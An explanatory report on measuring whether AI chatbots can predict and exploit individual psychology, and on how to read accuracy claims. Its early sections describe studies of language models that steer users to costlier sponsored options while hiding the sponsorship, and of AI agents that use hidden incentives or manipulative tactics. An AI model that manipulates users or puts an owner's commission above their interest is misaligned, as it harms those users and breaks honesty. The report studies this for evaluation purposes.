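# Can AI Systems Predict and Exploit an Individual's Psychology, and How Should This Be Measured?

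## What does it mean for an AI system to predict and exploit a person's psychology?

An AI system that predicts and exploits a person's psychology works out what the person feels, wants or fears, forecasts what they will do, and uses the forecast to steer them towards a choice against their own interest. Concern centres on chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to write fluently from huge amounts of text), because a chatbot can talk to each user in private and adjust its wording as it goes. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study parts of this ability under different names, including emotion recognition, persuasion, manipulation and theory of mind (understanding people's actions through their beliefs and wishes).

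Suppose a saver with $10,000 in a bank account asks a chatbot whether to invest it. She writes that prices keep rising, that she lies awake worrying about her pension, and that she has never bought a fund before. The chatbot can recommend a cheap fund that suits her, or a more expensive but otherwise identical one that pays the chatbot's owner a commission she doesn't know about. A human adviser might have a fiduciary duty to act in her best interest. A chatbot has no such duty, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out, and could put an advertiser first without the user noticing.

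In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by giving 23 language models the role of a booking assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. When offered a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked for a particular unsponsored flight, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but models that mentioned the alternative failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. All the users were written prompts, so the study measures what models recommend, not whether anyone would have paid.

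### Four steps from reading a person to changing a decision

To exploit the saver, the chatbot has to do four things:

1. Infer her state and traits: she is anxious, new to investing and probably inclined to trust advice.
2. Predict how she would respond to each message it could send.
3. Choose the message most likely to sell the expensive fund.
4. Change the decision, so that she buys a fund she would otherwise have left alone.

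The chatbot can succeed at one step and fail at another. It might identify her worry correctly but wrongly predict that a warning about inflation will make her buy, when it actually makes her close the chat window. It might predict her responses perfectly but have no message that would persuade her, because her brother has already talked her out of investing. It might also sell her the fund without inferring anything about her, by using a sales pitch that works on most people.

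Current models do some of this inferring and choosing without being asked. In the flight experiment, they recommended the sponsored ticket to 64% of users whose messages hinted at a well-paid job and 49% of those whose messages hinted at a poorly paid one. The models adjusted to the user, though here that mostly meant recommending the ticket less often to the people who could least afford it.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a system can do one of these steps without another. In each game, a persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The target started with only some of the facts. Learning two particular others would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all of them would lead it to choose a different one,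 so the persuader had to be selective. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half the games, and had to find out by asking in the rest.

At first the target was a program that followed its assigned values and ignored rhetoric. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, won 65% of the games in which it could see the target's knowledge and values, compared with 22% for human persuaders. When they had to discover this information, o3 won 6%, no better than the 10% the researchers set as chance, and humans won 29%. o3 could pick the right message when given a profile of the target, but it was bad at getting that profile itself. It asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

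The weakness mattered much less against people arguing from their own opinions. When o3 could see the target's views, it won 94% of games, compared with 54% for human persuaders. When the views were hidden, o3 won 43% and humans won 37%. In those hidden-view games, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.6 times per game and instead stated about five facts. The 94% rests on 18 games, and the researchers dropped more than half of all games because the target's opening choice did not fit their own survey answers. With looser exclusions, o3 still beat humans when views were visible, but the gap between its own two scores was no longer statistically significant. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model can persuade people even if it understands very little about them or fails a test of that understanding.

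### Predicting one person and predicting a crowd

Individual-level prediction means predicting what one particular person will feel, say or do. Aggregate prediction means predicting a group's average response, such as the result of a survey. A model can be excellent at aggregate prediction without being able to predict individuals. For example, it might correctly forecast that 60% of savers will buy after an inflation warning but be unable to identify which ones.

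How much the chatbot's owner gains from knowing each saver depends on how far the savers persuaded by one message overlap with those persuaded by another, which average success rates don't show. Suppose the inflation warning would sell the expensive fund to 60% of savers and a story about a contented customer would sell it to 40%. An owner who knows only those averages sends everyone the warning and sells to 60%. An owner who knows which messages work on each saver still sells to 60% if the story persuades only people the warning would also have persuaded. If the story instead persuades exactly the people the warning doesn't, this owner can send each saver the message that works and sell to 100%. The gain, here between 0 and 40 percentage points, is the personalisation effect, meaning the extra influence a system has when it knows about the individual, compared with the same system without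 that knowledge.

In politics, the gain from tailoring arguments looks small so far. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics added little, while including more facts helped. The small average effect of tailoring could mean that the same arguments work on most people, or that the models were poor at predicting who would respond to which arguments.

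### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

In this report, persuasion means influencing someone through reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation means influencing someone by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Exploitation means using knowledge of someone's emotions, biases or weaknesses to move them towards a choice that harms their interests.

Studies define persuasion and manipulation differently, which matters when comparing their results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as a harmful form of it. It also distinguishes process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to reason, from outcome harm, which is a change in belief or behaviour that leaves the person worse off. This distinction is useful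 because the two harms need separate measurements, one of how a message works and one of what happened to the person who read it.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and each has trouble with some ordinary example. A teenager nagging for a phone hides nothing, for example, and peer pressure need not involve a false belief. Definitions also disagree about intent, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists with incentives, covertness and harm as a point of difference between them. An algorithm that tries out thousands of notifications and keeps whichever ones raise sales could settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a human had picked them, although nobody intended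 it. Leaving intent out makes measurement simpler, because an experimenter can record what a chatbot wrote and what the reader then did, but has no comparable access to a motive.

An appeal to emotion can be legitimate, as when a chatbot warns a smoker of a real danger by showing frightening photographs of diseased lungs. If every such appeal were manipulation, much ordinary moral argument would be too. The philosopher Robert Noggle offers a better criterion, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that an emotion is faulty when it does not suit the situation. A smoker has good reason to fear lung cancer, but terror of losing everything by Friday does not suit a saver whose money is in a bank account. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act apply a slightly different test. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they accept appeals to emotion as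 lawful persuasion provided the system's objectives and workings are explained to the person. The saver's chatbot would fail that condition even if everything it wrote about inflation were true, because it does not disclose the commission.

Flattery can be manipulation without being exploitation. Suppose the chatbot tells the saver, without grounds, that she has a rare gift for finance, and she is so pleased that she finally opens the cheap fund and does well. This is manipulation because the praise is false, but it is not exploitation because she gained. An evaluation that measured only outcomes would miss the manipulation, and one that only counted tactics would score it the same as a swindle. Sincere charm is harder to classify, and reasonable people will disagree about it.

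A salesperson who notices a customer hesitate at the price has made an inference but has not yet influenced her. Responding by working out what the fee comes to over ten years is persuasion, and reading the customer well makes it more effective. Inventing a deadline is manipulation. If the salesperson invents it because this customer panics under time pressure, and the product is bad for her, it is also exploitation. Real sales talk mixes these, and El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) concede in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Judging single messages is probably more workable than judging whole conversations.

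### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Even with these terms defined, "can this chatbot exploit the saver?" could be a question about capability, propensity or efficacy. Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up to perform at its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". Propensity is how often a model does something without being asked. Efficacy is how much a model's attempts change what people believe or do, compared with a group that did not receive them.

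A model can be very capable of exploiting a person's psychology but rarely inclined to do so. For example, a model whose developer trained it to put users first may consistently recommend a cheap fund, yet still write a ruthless sales pitch on request. This inclination, or propensity, also shifts with small changes in wording. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that one short request from the user, about thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process), removed the effect in every model. The paper does not extend that reassurance to harmful sponsored products. But when Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer, it often recommended the sponsored flight more than it had before. A single propensity score therefore describes a model's behavior under particular instructions.

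A chatbot that never manipulates people may have a low propensity to do so, or it may be bad at it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for failing to distinguish low propensity from low capability. To tell them apart, testers need elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the model's best performance.

Using manipulative tactics more often does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues found such tactics in 30.3% of a model's replies when they told it to use them and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal, but the model was often equally effective at changing participants' minds in both cases.

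### The held-out test and the randomised experiment

Different steps need different tests, and the basic one for inference and prediction is the held-out test. Suppose researchers have the messages and eventual choices of 2,000 savers. They build a predictor using data from 1,500 of them, then test whether it can predict the choices of the other 500 from their messages. Without this separation, a program that had only memorised its examples would seem to predict people's choices accurately. Holding out new people is the right test for a chatbot that meets strangers, while holding out new decisions by people already in the data is right for one with a year of somebody's conversations on file. In both cases, researchers need to compare the score with a baseline, because if 80% of savers leave their money in the bank, a predictor that always guesses they will do so is 80% accurate.

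A good score on such a test does not show that the chatbot influenced anyone, because a saver it correctly predicted would buy the expensive fund may have been about to buy it anyway. Measuring influence requires a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign half the savers at random to the chatbot and half to a neutral information sheet. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in worry, wealth and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If 40% of the chatbot group then buy the expensive fund and 25% of the other group do, the best estimate is that the chatbot caused the 15-point difference, though chance may have made the gap larger or smaller. If savers chose their own group, anxious savers might be more likely to choose the chatbot, and their anxiety could explain some of the difference. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible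 to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a trial of this kind, in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with the help of either a neutral AI agent or one with hidden incentives. The agent with hidden incentives shifted people's choices towards harmful options.

To test whether the chatbot's reading of each person made any difference, researchers can send some savers the message the chatbot chose for them and others a message it chose for somebody else. If both groups buy at the same rate, matching the message to the person added nothing. Comparing the chatbot with an information sheet can't test this, because the chatbot's messages might sell better no matter who receives them.

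## What must be known before "93 percent accurate" means anything?

Suppose the company behind the saver's chatbot advertises that the chatbot predicts individual psychological responses with 93% accuracy. A search of the web, news and preprints found no published study that establishes this figure for any AI system, though it may have missed one in a psychology or medical journal. The closest claim comes from the New York startup millionways, which launched a "Large Psychology Model" named Thorsten-4 in November 2026. *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the company claims 90% predictive accuracy and says it checked the model against psychological assessments and people's later behaviour. The article gives no baseline for the 90% and does not identify the behaviour. According to the article, the company would need to define in advance what it is predicting,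 test the model on new people and publish its errors to prove that the model works.

Other impressive claims are about groups. Bain's *synthetic customers earn their stripes* reports that digital twins (language models supplied with data about particular people) replicated about 90% of the key outcomes of an earlier customer study. The outcomes it charts include the average importance of each product feature, so this is aggregate prediction. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* has a headline about predicting human thoughts, but the researchers it covers caution that predicting average responses does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

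In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Chiron, on records of people's answers, choices and writing. Averaged over 29 subject areas, Chiron predicted 50.4% of withheld answers exactly, while general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted between 38% and 42%. A score of 93% would be a very large advance on this test but might be no advance on an easier one.

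To interpret "93 percent accurate", a buyer would need to know what the system predicted, how many answers were possible, whose answers they were and how far ahead it predicted them. The buyer would also need to know what a simple rule would have scored, and whether the system had already seen the people or answers in the test.

### What counts as a correct prediction

A "psychological response" could be a click, a mood, an answer to a questionnaire or a decision to buy, and some of these are much easier to predict than others. If the saver says she often worries about money, she will probably also say that retirement makes her anxious. A model can predict the second answer from the first even if it can't predict whether she will buy a fund. In much of Chiron's test, the model predicted some of a person's survey answers from their other answers to the same survey. It is also much harder to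 predict that she will buy a year in advance than after she has asked where to sign.

The number of possible answers sets how well a random guesser would do, which is 50% with two options and 14% with seven. But some studies give credit for near misses, and then even random guesses can score well. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ range of the scale)

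If the saver rates her worry as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the error is 1 and the range is 6, so the model is 83% accurate despite getting her answer wrong. Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies in which people answered new questions and a language model, mostly GPT-4.1 from April 2025, predicted their answers. They varied how much the model knew about each person:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
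|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points over the same model with no personal information, so someone who saw only the bottom row could wrongly think that the model knew these people fairly well. On this measure, a company could even reach 93% without a model. If 58% of savers rate their worry as 4, 21% choose 3 and 21% choose 5, always guessing 4 gives an average error of 0.42, or an accuracy of 93%.

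Accuracy can also understate how much a model knows about individuals. The correlation in the table measures how well the predictions track differences between people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. For a question about feeling a lack of control, giving the model the full set of answers instead of demographic facts raised the accuracy of its predicted ratings only from 89.2% to 90.7%, but raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. The model became much better at telling who felt more or less in control, which is what someone choosing targets would want.

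An average can also hide differences between groups. A system that is 95% accurate for 90% of savers and 75% accurate for the other 10% is 93% accurate overall. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

### Base rates and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a bank offers the expensive fund to 1,000 savers and 930 decline. A program that always predicts "decline" is 93% accurate but has no skill at telling savers apart. Cohen's kappa is a score that corrects for this:

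kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the accuracy the program would have on average if someone shuffled its predictions among the savers. Shuffling makes no difference when every prediction is "decline", so chance agreement is also 93% and kappa is (0.93 − 0.93) ÷ (1 − 0.93) = 0.

A far more useful program could have the same accuracy. Suppose it predicts that 70 savers will accept, and 35 of them do. It is wrong about the other 35 and about the 35 acceptors it missed, so it is right about 930 of the 1,000. Chance agreement is now 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87, and kappa is about 0.46. Half the people on its list accept the offer, compared with 7% of savers in general, so a salesperson would pay for the list, while the first program would be of no use to them.

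Even a psychological test that measures something real can fail to beat the base rate. Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, measured how willing 181 people were to wait for a larger reward, then used the results to predict behaviors such as smoking, gambling and paying credit cards late. For gambling, always guessing the most common answer was right 83% of the time, while predictions from each of the three versions of the patience test were right 82% of the time.

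Their second study used survey data on 7,127 Americans. Patience was significantly related to behaviour in 47 of 64 statistical tests on yes-or-no outcomes. Yet a model using patience was right about whether someone was overweight 71.6% of the time, while guessing "overweight" for everyone was right 71.7% of the time. With thousands of people, a relationship can be statistically significant but far too weak to help predict anyone's behaviour.

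### Rare targets

Exploitation often depends on finding a small group, such as savers who would panic under a false deadline. Two numbers describe how well a system does this. Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable people it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. Suppose both are 93%, and 5% of savers are vulnerable. Out of 10,000 savers, the system flags 465 of the 500 who are vulnerable. It also flags 7% of the other 9,500, which is 665 people. Only 465 of the 1,130 people it flags are vulnerable, or about 41%. This share is the positive predictive value:

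positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

If only 1% of savers were vulnerable, the share of flagged savers who were actually vulnerable would fall to about 12%. The system's overall accuracy would be 93% whether 5% or 1% of savers were vulnerable. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at 95% in the first case and 99% in the second.

Whether 41% is good depends on who uses the system. A bank that froze flagged customers' accounts to protect them would be wrong more often than right. A swindler who phoned the flagged customers would reach vulnerable people about eight times as often as by calling at random, and might not care about the calls to everyone else.

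### Rankings and probabilities

Many systems give each person a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses a cut-off. Researchers often summarise such a system by its AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

AUC = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs (a tie counts as half)

Suppose two savers who bought the fund had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who didn't had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a buyer with a non-buyer, and the buyer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

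An AUC of 0.93 is a weaker result than 93% sensitivity and specificity, though it is easy to mistake for 93% accuracy. If the scores of vulnerable and non-vulnerable savers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to about 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity at the cut-off where the two are equal. If 5% of savers are vulnerable, only about 23% of the people flagged at that cut-off would be vulnerable. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare vulnerable savers are.

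AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the savers it gives a 70% chance of buying do buy. Calibration isn't enough either, because if 7% of savers buy, a system that gives every saver a 7% chance is calibrated but doesn't distinguish buyers from non-buyers.

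The log score rewards a system both for distinguishing between people and for giving accurate probabilities. For each prediction, it is:

log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A lower log score is better. If the system gives the saver an 80% chance of buying, its score is 0.22 if she buys and 1.61 if she doesn't. Researchers average the scores for everyone in the test. When 93% of savers decline, giving everyone a 93% chance of declining scores an average of 0.25. A system that is right 93% of the time but always gives its prediction a 99.9% chance scores 0.48, which is worse. Both are 93% accurate, but anyone who trusted the second system's probabilities would expect 1 mistake in 1,000 predictions and get about 70.

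### The noise ceiling and normalised accuracy

People don't always give the same answer twice. If the saver says on Monday that she would buy the fund and on Friday that she wouldn't, no system that predicts the same answer for both days can be right both times. The best score any predictor could reach, given this inconsistency, is the noise ceiling. Researchers usually estimate it by asking people the same questions again, then report:

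normalised accuracy = agreement with the model ÷ agreement with the person's own earlier answers

If a model matches 75% of people's answers and people match 81% of their own earlier answers, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.75 ÷ 0.81, or about 93%. This is a fair way to compare a model with what might be possible, but the model still gets about a quarter of the answers wrong. Peng and colleagues report that an earlier study of the same digital twins found an average accuracy of 72%, which became 88% after this adjustment. They also cite a normalised accuracy of 85% for twins based on interviews with more than 1,000 people.

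Normalised accuracy depends on the time between the two sets of answers. Arfer and Luhmann cite an experiment in which people made the same choice between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one in 73% of identical trials a year apart. Measured against that 73%, a model with only 68% raw accuracy would have a normalised accuracy of 93%. A fair comparison would retest people over the same interval as the prediction.

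Self-consistency is also only a rough estimate of the ceiling, and a model can exceed it. If savers each decline an offer 80% of the time, at random, two answers from the same saver agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A program that always predicts "decline" has no skill but is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 80/68, or 118%.

### Small samples and leaked answers

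If the company tested its chatbot on 100 savers and got 93 right, the true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower. A standard formula for the 95% range, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of predictions and z is 1.96. With 93 right out of 100, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%. With 930 right out of 1,000, it runs from about 91% to 94%. The formula assumes that the predictions are independent, so 100 predictions about five people would leave much more uncertainty than 100 predictions about 100 people.

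It also assumes that the company ran one test and reported it. Suppose the company instead built 20 versions of the chatbot, each truly 88% accurate, and tried each on a different group of 100 savers. There is about an 80% chance that at least one version would score 93% or more by luck. The company could check whether the winner's score was luck by testing it again on new savers.

A larger problem is leakage, where information about the test answers gets into the system beforehand. The crudest form is testing a predictor on the same data used to build it. In *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019) found that 81% of recent studies reporting the accuracy of language-based lie detection had done this. They simulated a method that scored statements on 19 features unrelated to lying. With 40 participants, it could appear up to 84%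 accurate, because with so many features some combination will separate any small set of lies from truths. For a method with weak but real signals, testing on the same data inflated accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points at sample sizes typical of the field.

They then reanalysed real data on Scientific Content Analysis, a lie-detection method that some American federal agencies have trained staff to use. Its accuracy was 61.5% when they built and tested a predictor on the same statements. When they tested each statement with a predictor built from the others, accuracy fell to 51.3%, no better than chance.

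Answers can leak to language models in ways that are harder to notice, because the models' training text may include the studies that researchers use to test them. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic, much-published experiment but failed to reproduce it in a new one. The input can also give away the answer. If the saver's messages include "I've decided to go for it", a model can predict that she will buy without inferring much about her psychology.

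A system can handle new people better than new kinds of question, or the reverse. When Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on new people in subject areas it had trained on, it got 52.2% of answers right, about 10 points more than the best general-purpose model. In four areas it had not trained on for prediction, it got 39.1% right and led by only about 2 points. The other models also did worse in those areas, so the questions may have been harder, but the smaller lead suggests that much of Chiron's advantage came from familiarity with particular questionnaires. Ye and colleagues compare Chiron mainly with other language models, and without the score from always choosing the most common answer, it is hard to know how much any of these models had learned about individuals.

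### Ten predictions in a row

Steering someone through a conversation may require several correct predictions. If each is right 93% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all n are right is 0.93ⁿ. For ten predictions this is about 48%, so a plan that needed all ten to be right would fail slightly more than half the time.

Errors about the same person are probably not independent, though. At the extreme, a system might always be right about 93% of savers and always wrong about the rest. The ten-step plan would then work on 93% of savers. A chatbot can also read each reply before choosing its next message, so one wrong guess doesn't have to ruin the conversation. Researchers therefore have to test whole conversations to learn how much a system can do in one.

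### When modest accuracy is enough

A system can be profitable or harmful with accuracy far below 93%. Traders can make money by being right slightly more often than wrong over many bets, and millionways sells them signals drawn from companies' earnings calls. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the company says an unnamed hedge fund began trading a $50 million portfolio with its product in 2026. This is weak evidence that the signals work, because the 37% return millionways cites came from testing and excludes trading costs, and the company disclosed no live return.

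The arithmetic is similar for the saver's chatbot. Suppose it has ten million users, 5% of whom would buy the expensive fund if the chatbot pitched it to them, but not otherwise. Each sale earns the owner $15, and each pitch costs $1, mostly because some users get annoyed and leave. Pitching to everyone would produce 500,000 sales and lose the owner $2.5 million.

With a poor predictor (60% sensitivity and 60% specificity), the chatbot picks out 300,000 of the 500,000 potential buyers, along with 3.8 million people who won't buy. The 4.1 million pitches cost $4.1 million and earn $4.5 million, so the owner makes $400,000. The predictor turns a loss into a profit even though it is only 60% accurate and always guessing "won't buy" would be 95% accurate. If the expensive fund costs each buyer $100 a year more than the cheap one, the 300,000 buyers together lose $30 million a year.

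## What did well-known 93 percent figures turn out to measure?

Three well-known figures of about 93% come from research on where people go, what their Facebook Likes reveal and which couples divorce. The location figure is an upper limit on prediction accuracy, which the researchers calculated without making any predictions. The Facebook figure is an AUC for telling men from women. The divorce figure is the share of couples classified correctly, but the researchers probably tested their formula on the same couples they used to build it.

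### Phone locations and Fano's inequality

Song and colleagues (2010) asked in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* how well any program could predict a person's location from their past movements. They used three months of billing records from 50,000 mobile phone users, chosen from about 10 million because they visited more than two places and used their phones at least once every two hours on average. Each record gave the nearest phone tower, which typically covers about 3 square kilometres. A correct prediction would name the tower a person was near in a given hour.

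The researchers first estimated each user's entropy, which measures how uncertain the next location is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among 64 places has 6 bits. If users had moved at random among the places they visited, a typical user's entropy would have been about 6 bits. When the researchers accounted for how often users visited each place and in what order, the typical entropy was about 0.8 bits, less than that of a coin toss.

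They then converted entropy into accuracy using Fano's inequality, a result from information theory:

S = H(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1)

H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

Here S is the person's entropy, N is the number of places they visit, and P is the highest share of correct predictions any program could achieve. H(P) is the uncertainty about whether a prediction is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about where the person is when it is wrong. This second term treats the remaining N − 1 places as equally likely, so that each error accounts for as much uncertainty as possible. The formula therefore gives the smallest error rate compatible with the person's entropy.

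For someone who visits 75 places, a P of 0.93 gives H(P) = 0.366 and (1 − P) log₂ 74 = 0.435. These add up to 0.80 bits, the typical entropy in the study. The number of places has little effect on the limit, which is still about 91% for someone with the same entropy who visits 22 places.

Song and colleagues calculated the limit separately for each user. The limits clustered around 93%, and none fell below 80%. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as people who stayed within ten. The researchers wrote that making predictions was beyond the paper's goals. But a news story carried by KDnuggets, *Study Makes It Official* (2010), told readers that Albert-László Barabási, one of the researchers, could predict their location at any time with an average accuracy of 93%.

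Song and colleagues found that simply guessing a person's most common location for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 90% at night and dipped around lunchtime and in the early evening, when people were on the move. The 70% figure probably slightly overstates how well the rule would predict future locations, because the researchers identified each person's most common locations from the same records they used to test the guesses. A typical user's location was missing for about 70% of hours, leaving around four recorded locations for each hour of the week.

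The limit is also high because people mostly stay put. Someone who changes place twice a day is where they were an hour earlier in 22 of every 24 hours. A program that always predicts "no change" would be right about them 92% of the time but would miss every move. *From A to B* (2016), which re-estimated the limits using GPS traces from 604 people, notes that the earlier limits above 90% came from work on predicting where someone will be in the next time slot. Predicting where they will go when they next leave is a different and probably harder task.

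In *Approaching the Limit of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues calculated a limit of 88%, rather than 93%, for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. They then predicted the users' movements with Markov models, which predict the next place from the last one or the last few. The models were right 87% of the time on stationary trajectories, where the statistical pattern of movement stays the same over time, and 95% of the time on the others. The 95% doesn't refute Fano's inequality, because the 88% summarises a whole population, some of whom are easier to predict than others, and because standard ways of estimating entropy assume that habits don't change.

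The 93% limit also applies only to programs that know nothing except past locations. A chatbot that had read the saver's calendar could exceed it when predicting where she will be on the day of her dental appointment. We can learn little about her psychology from the limit, because she may be at home at 3 a.m. every night and still be hard to predict when she decides what to do with her $10,000.

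### Facebook Likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) did predict individuals' traits. The researchers studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and Likes, some of whom had also taken psychological tests. They reduced each person's Likes to as many as 100 scores, based on which things people tended to like together. They then ran a held-out test by dividing the volunteers into ten groups and predicting the traits of the people in each group with equations fitted to the other nine.

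The paper reports that the model correctly classified men and women in 93% of cases. But each "case" is a pair of one random man and one random woman, so the 93% is an AUC. If the model's scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example, it would be right about a single user roughly 85% of the time. Always guessing "woman" would be right 62% of the time, because that is the share of volunteers who were women.

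For traits measured on a scale, such as openness to new experiences, Kosinski and colleagues report correlations instead. Assuming bell curves again, a correlation r can be converted into the chance of correctly saying which of two random people scores higher:

chance = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

This puts the paper's results in similar units:

| Trait | Published result | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
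|---|---|---|
| Gender | AUC 0.93 | 93% |
| Age | r = 0.75 | 77% |
| Openness | r = 0.43 | 64% |
| Extraversion | r = 0.40 | 63% |
| Satisfaction with life | r = 0.17 | 55% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the personality predictions, because two random people may be almost equally open, while the pairs in the gender test always differ in gender. If every pair had one volunteer from the more open half and one from the less open half, the 64% would rise to about 70%, which is still far below 93%.

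Kosinski and colleagues describe Likes as roughly as informative about openness as the personality test itself, because the model's predictions correlated with openness scores at 0.43, while the scores of people who took the test twice correlated at only 0.50. But the 0.50 is low mostly because the test was weak, with just 20 questions for five traits. If a test score is a stable trait plus random error, even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with the score at √0.50, or about 0.71. The model therefore achieved about 61% of the highest possible correlation, not the 86% you get by dividing 0.43 by 0.50.

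Later research found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A second meta-analysis, from 2020, found an average of about 0.3.

These weaker results matter more for exploitation than the gender result does. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that an online insurance advert might emphasise security to emotionally unstable users and threats to stable ones. They predicted emotional stability, among other traits, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.30, so the advertiser would correctly pick the less stable of two people 55% to 60% of the time. That may be enough to make money across millions of users, as with the saver's chatbot, but it is very weak evidence about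 any one of them.

An AUC can be even more misleading for a small group. The paper reports an AUC of 0.88 for distinguishing gay men from straight men, and its labels put 4.3% of the men in the gay group. If the scores follow bell curves, a model with that AUC could correctly classify about 80% of each group, but only about 15% of the men it flagged as gay would carry that label. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life. It's also hard to avoid these predictions by being discreet. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on popular ones such as "Britney Spears".

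### Predicting divorce

In 1992, the psychologist John Gottman and two colleagues interviewed 52 married couples about their history and had them discuss a disagreement for 15 minutes. They focused on seven variables, including the couple's affection, their disappointment with the marriage and how much they saw themselves as a team. The Gottman Institute says the researchers could predict with over 94% accuracy which couples would be together three years later, though its *Research FAQ* gives the figure as 93.6%. That matches 44 couples out of 47 but no whole number out of 52, so the researchers probably scored 47 couples.

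Slate's *Can You Really Predict the Success of a Marriage in 15 Minutes?* (2010) explains how Gottman obtained such figures, using the example of a 1998 study of 57 newlywed couples. His team filmed each couple arguing, coded their behaviour and checked three to six years later whether they had divorced. Gottman then used a computer to find the equation that best separated the couples who divorced from those who didn't, based on both the codes and the known outcomes. Its reported accuracy was 83%. Slate writes that each of his papers used a new equation, and that he never tested one on a fresh sample.

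Fitting an equation to so few couples can make useless variables look informative. Suppose the seven variables in the 1992 study had nothing to do with divorce. An equation fitted to n couples would still, on average, appear to explain this share of the variation in who divorced:

share explained by luck = 7 ÷ (n − 1)

For 47 couples this is 15%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39. Kosinski and colleagues found almost exactly the same correlation for extraversion, but theirs came from people they had left out of the fitting. A correlation that arose by chance in the 47 couples would disappear with new couples.

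It's also easy to be right about most couples, because most stay married for the first few years. The Gottman Institute illustrates John Gottman's work on newlyweds with an urn of 130 white balls, for couples who stayed married, and 17 red ones, for couples who divorced. Someone who always guessed "white" would be right 88% of the time, yet the institute argues that guessing colours with 90% accuracy by chance would be practically impossible.

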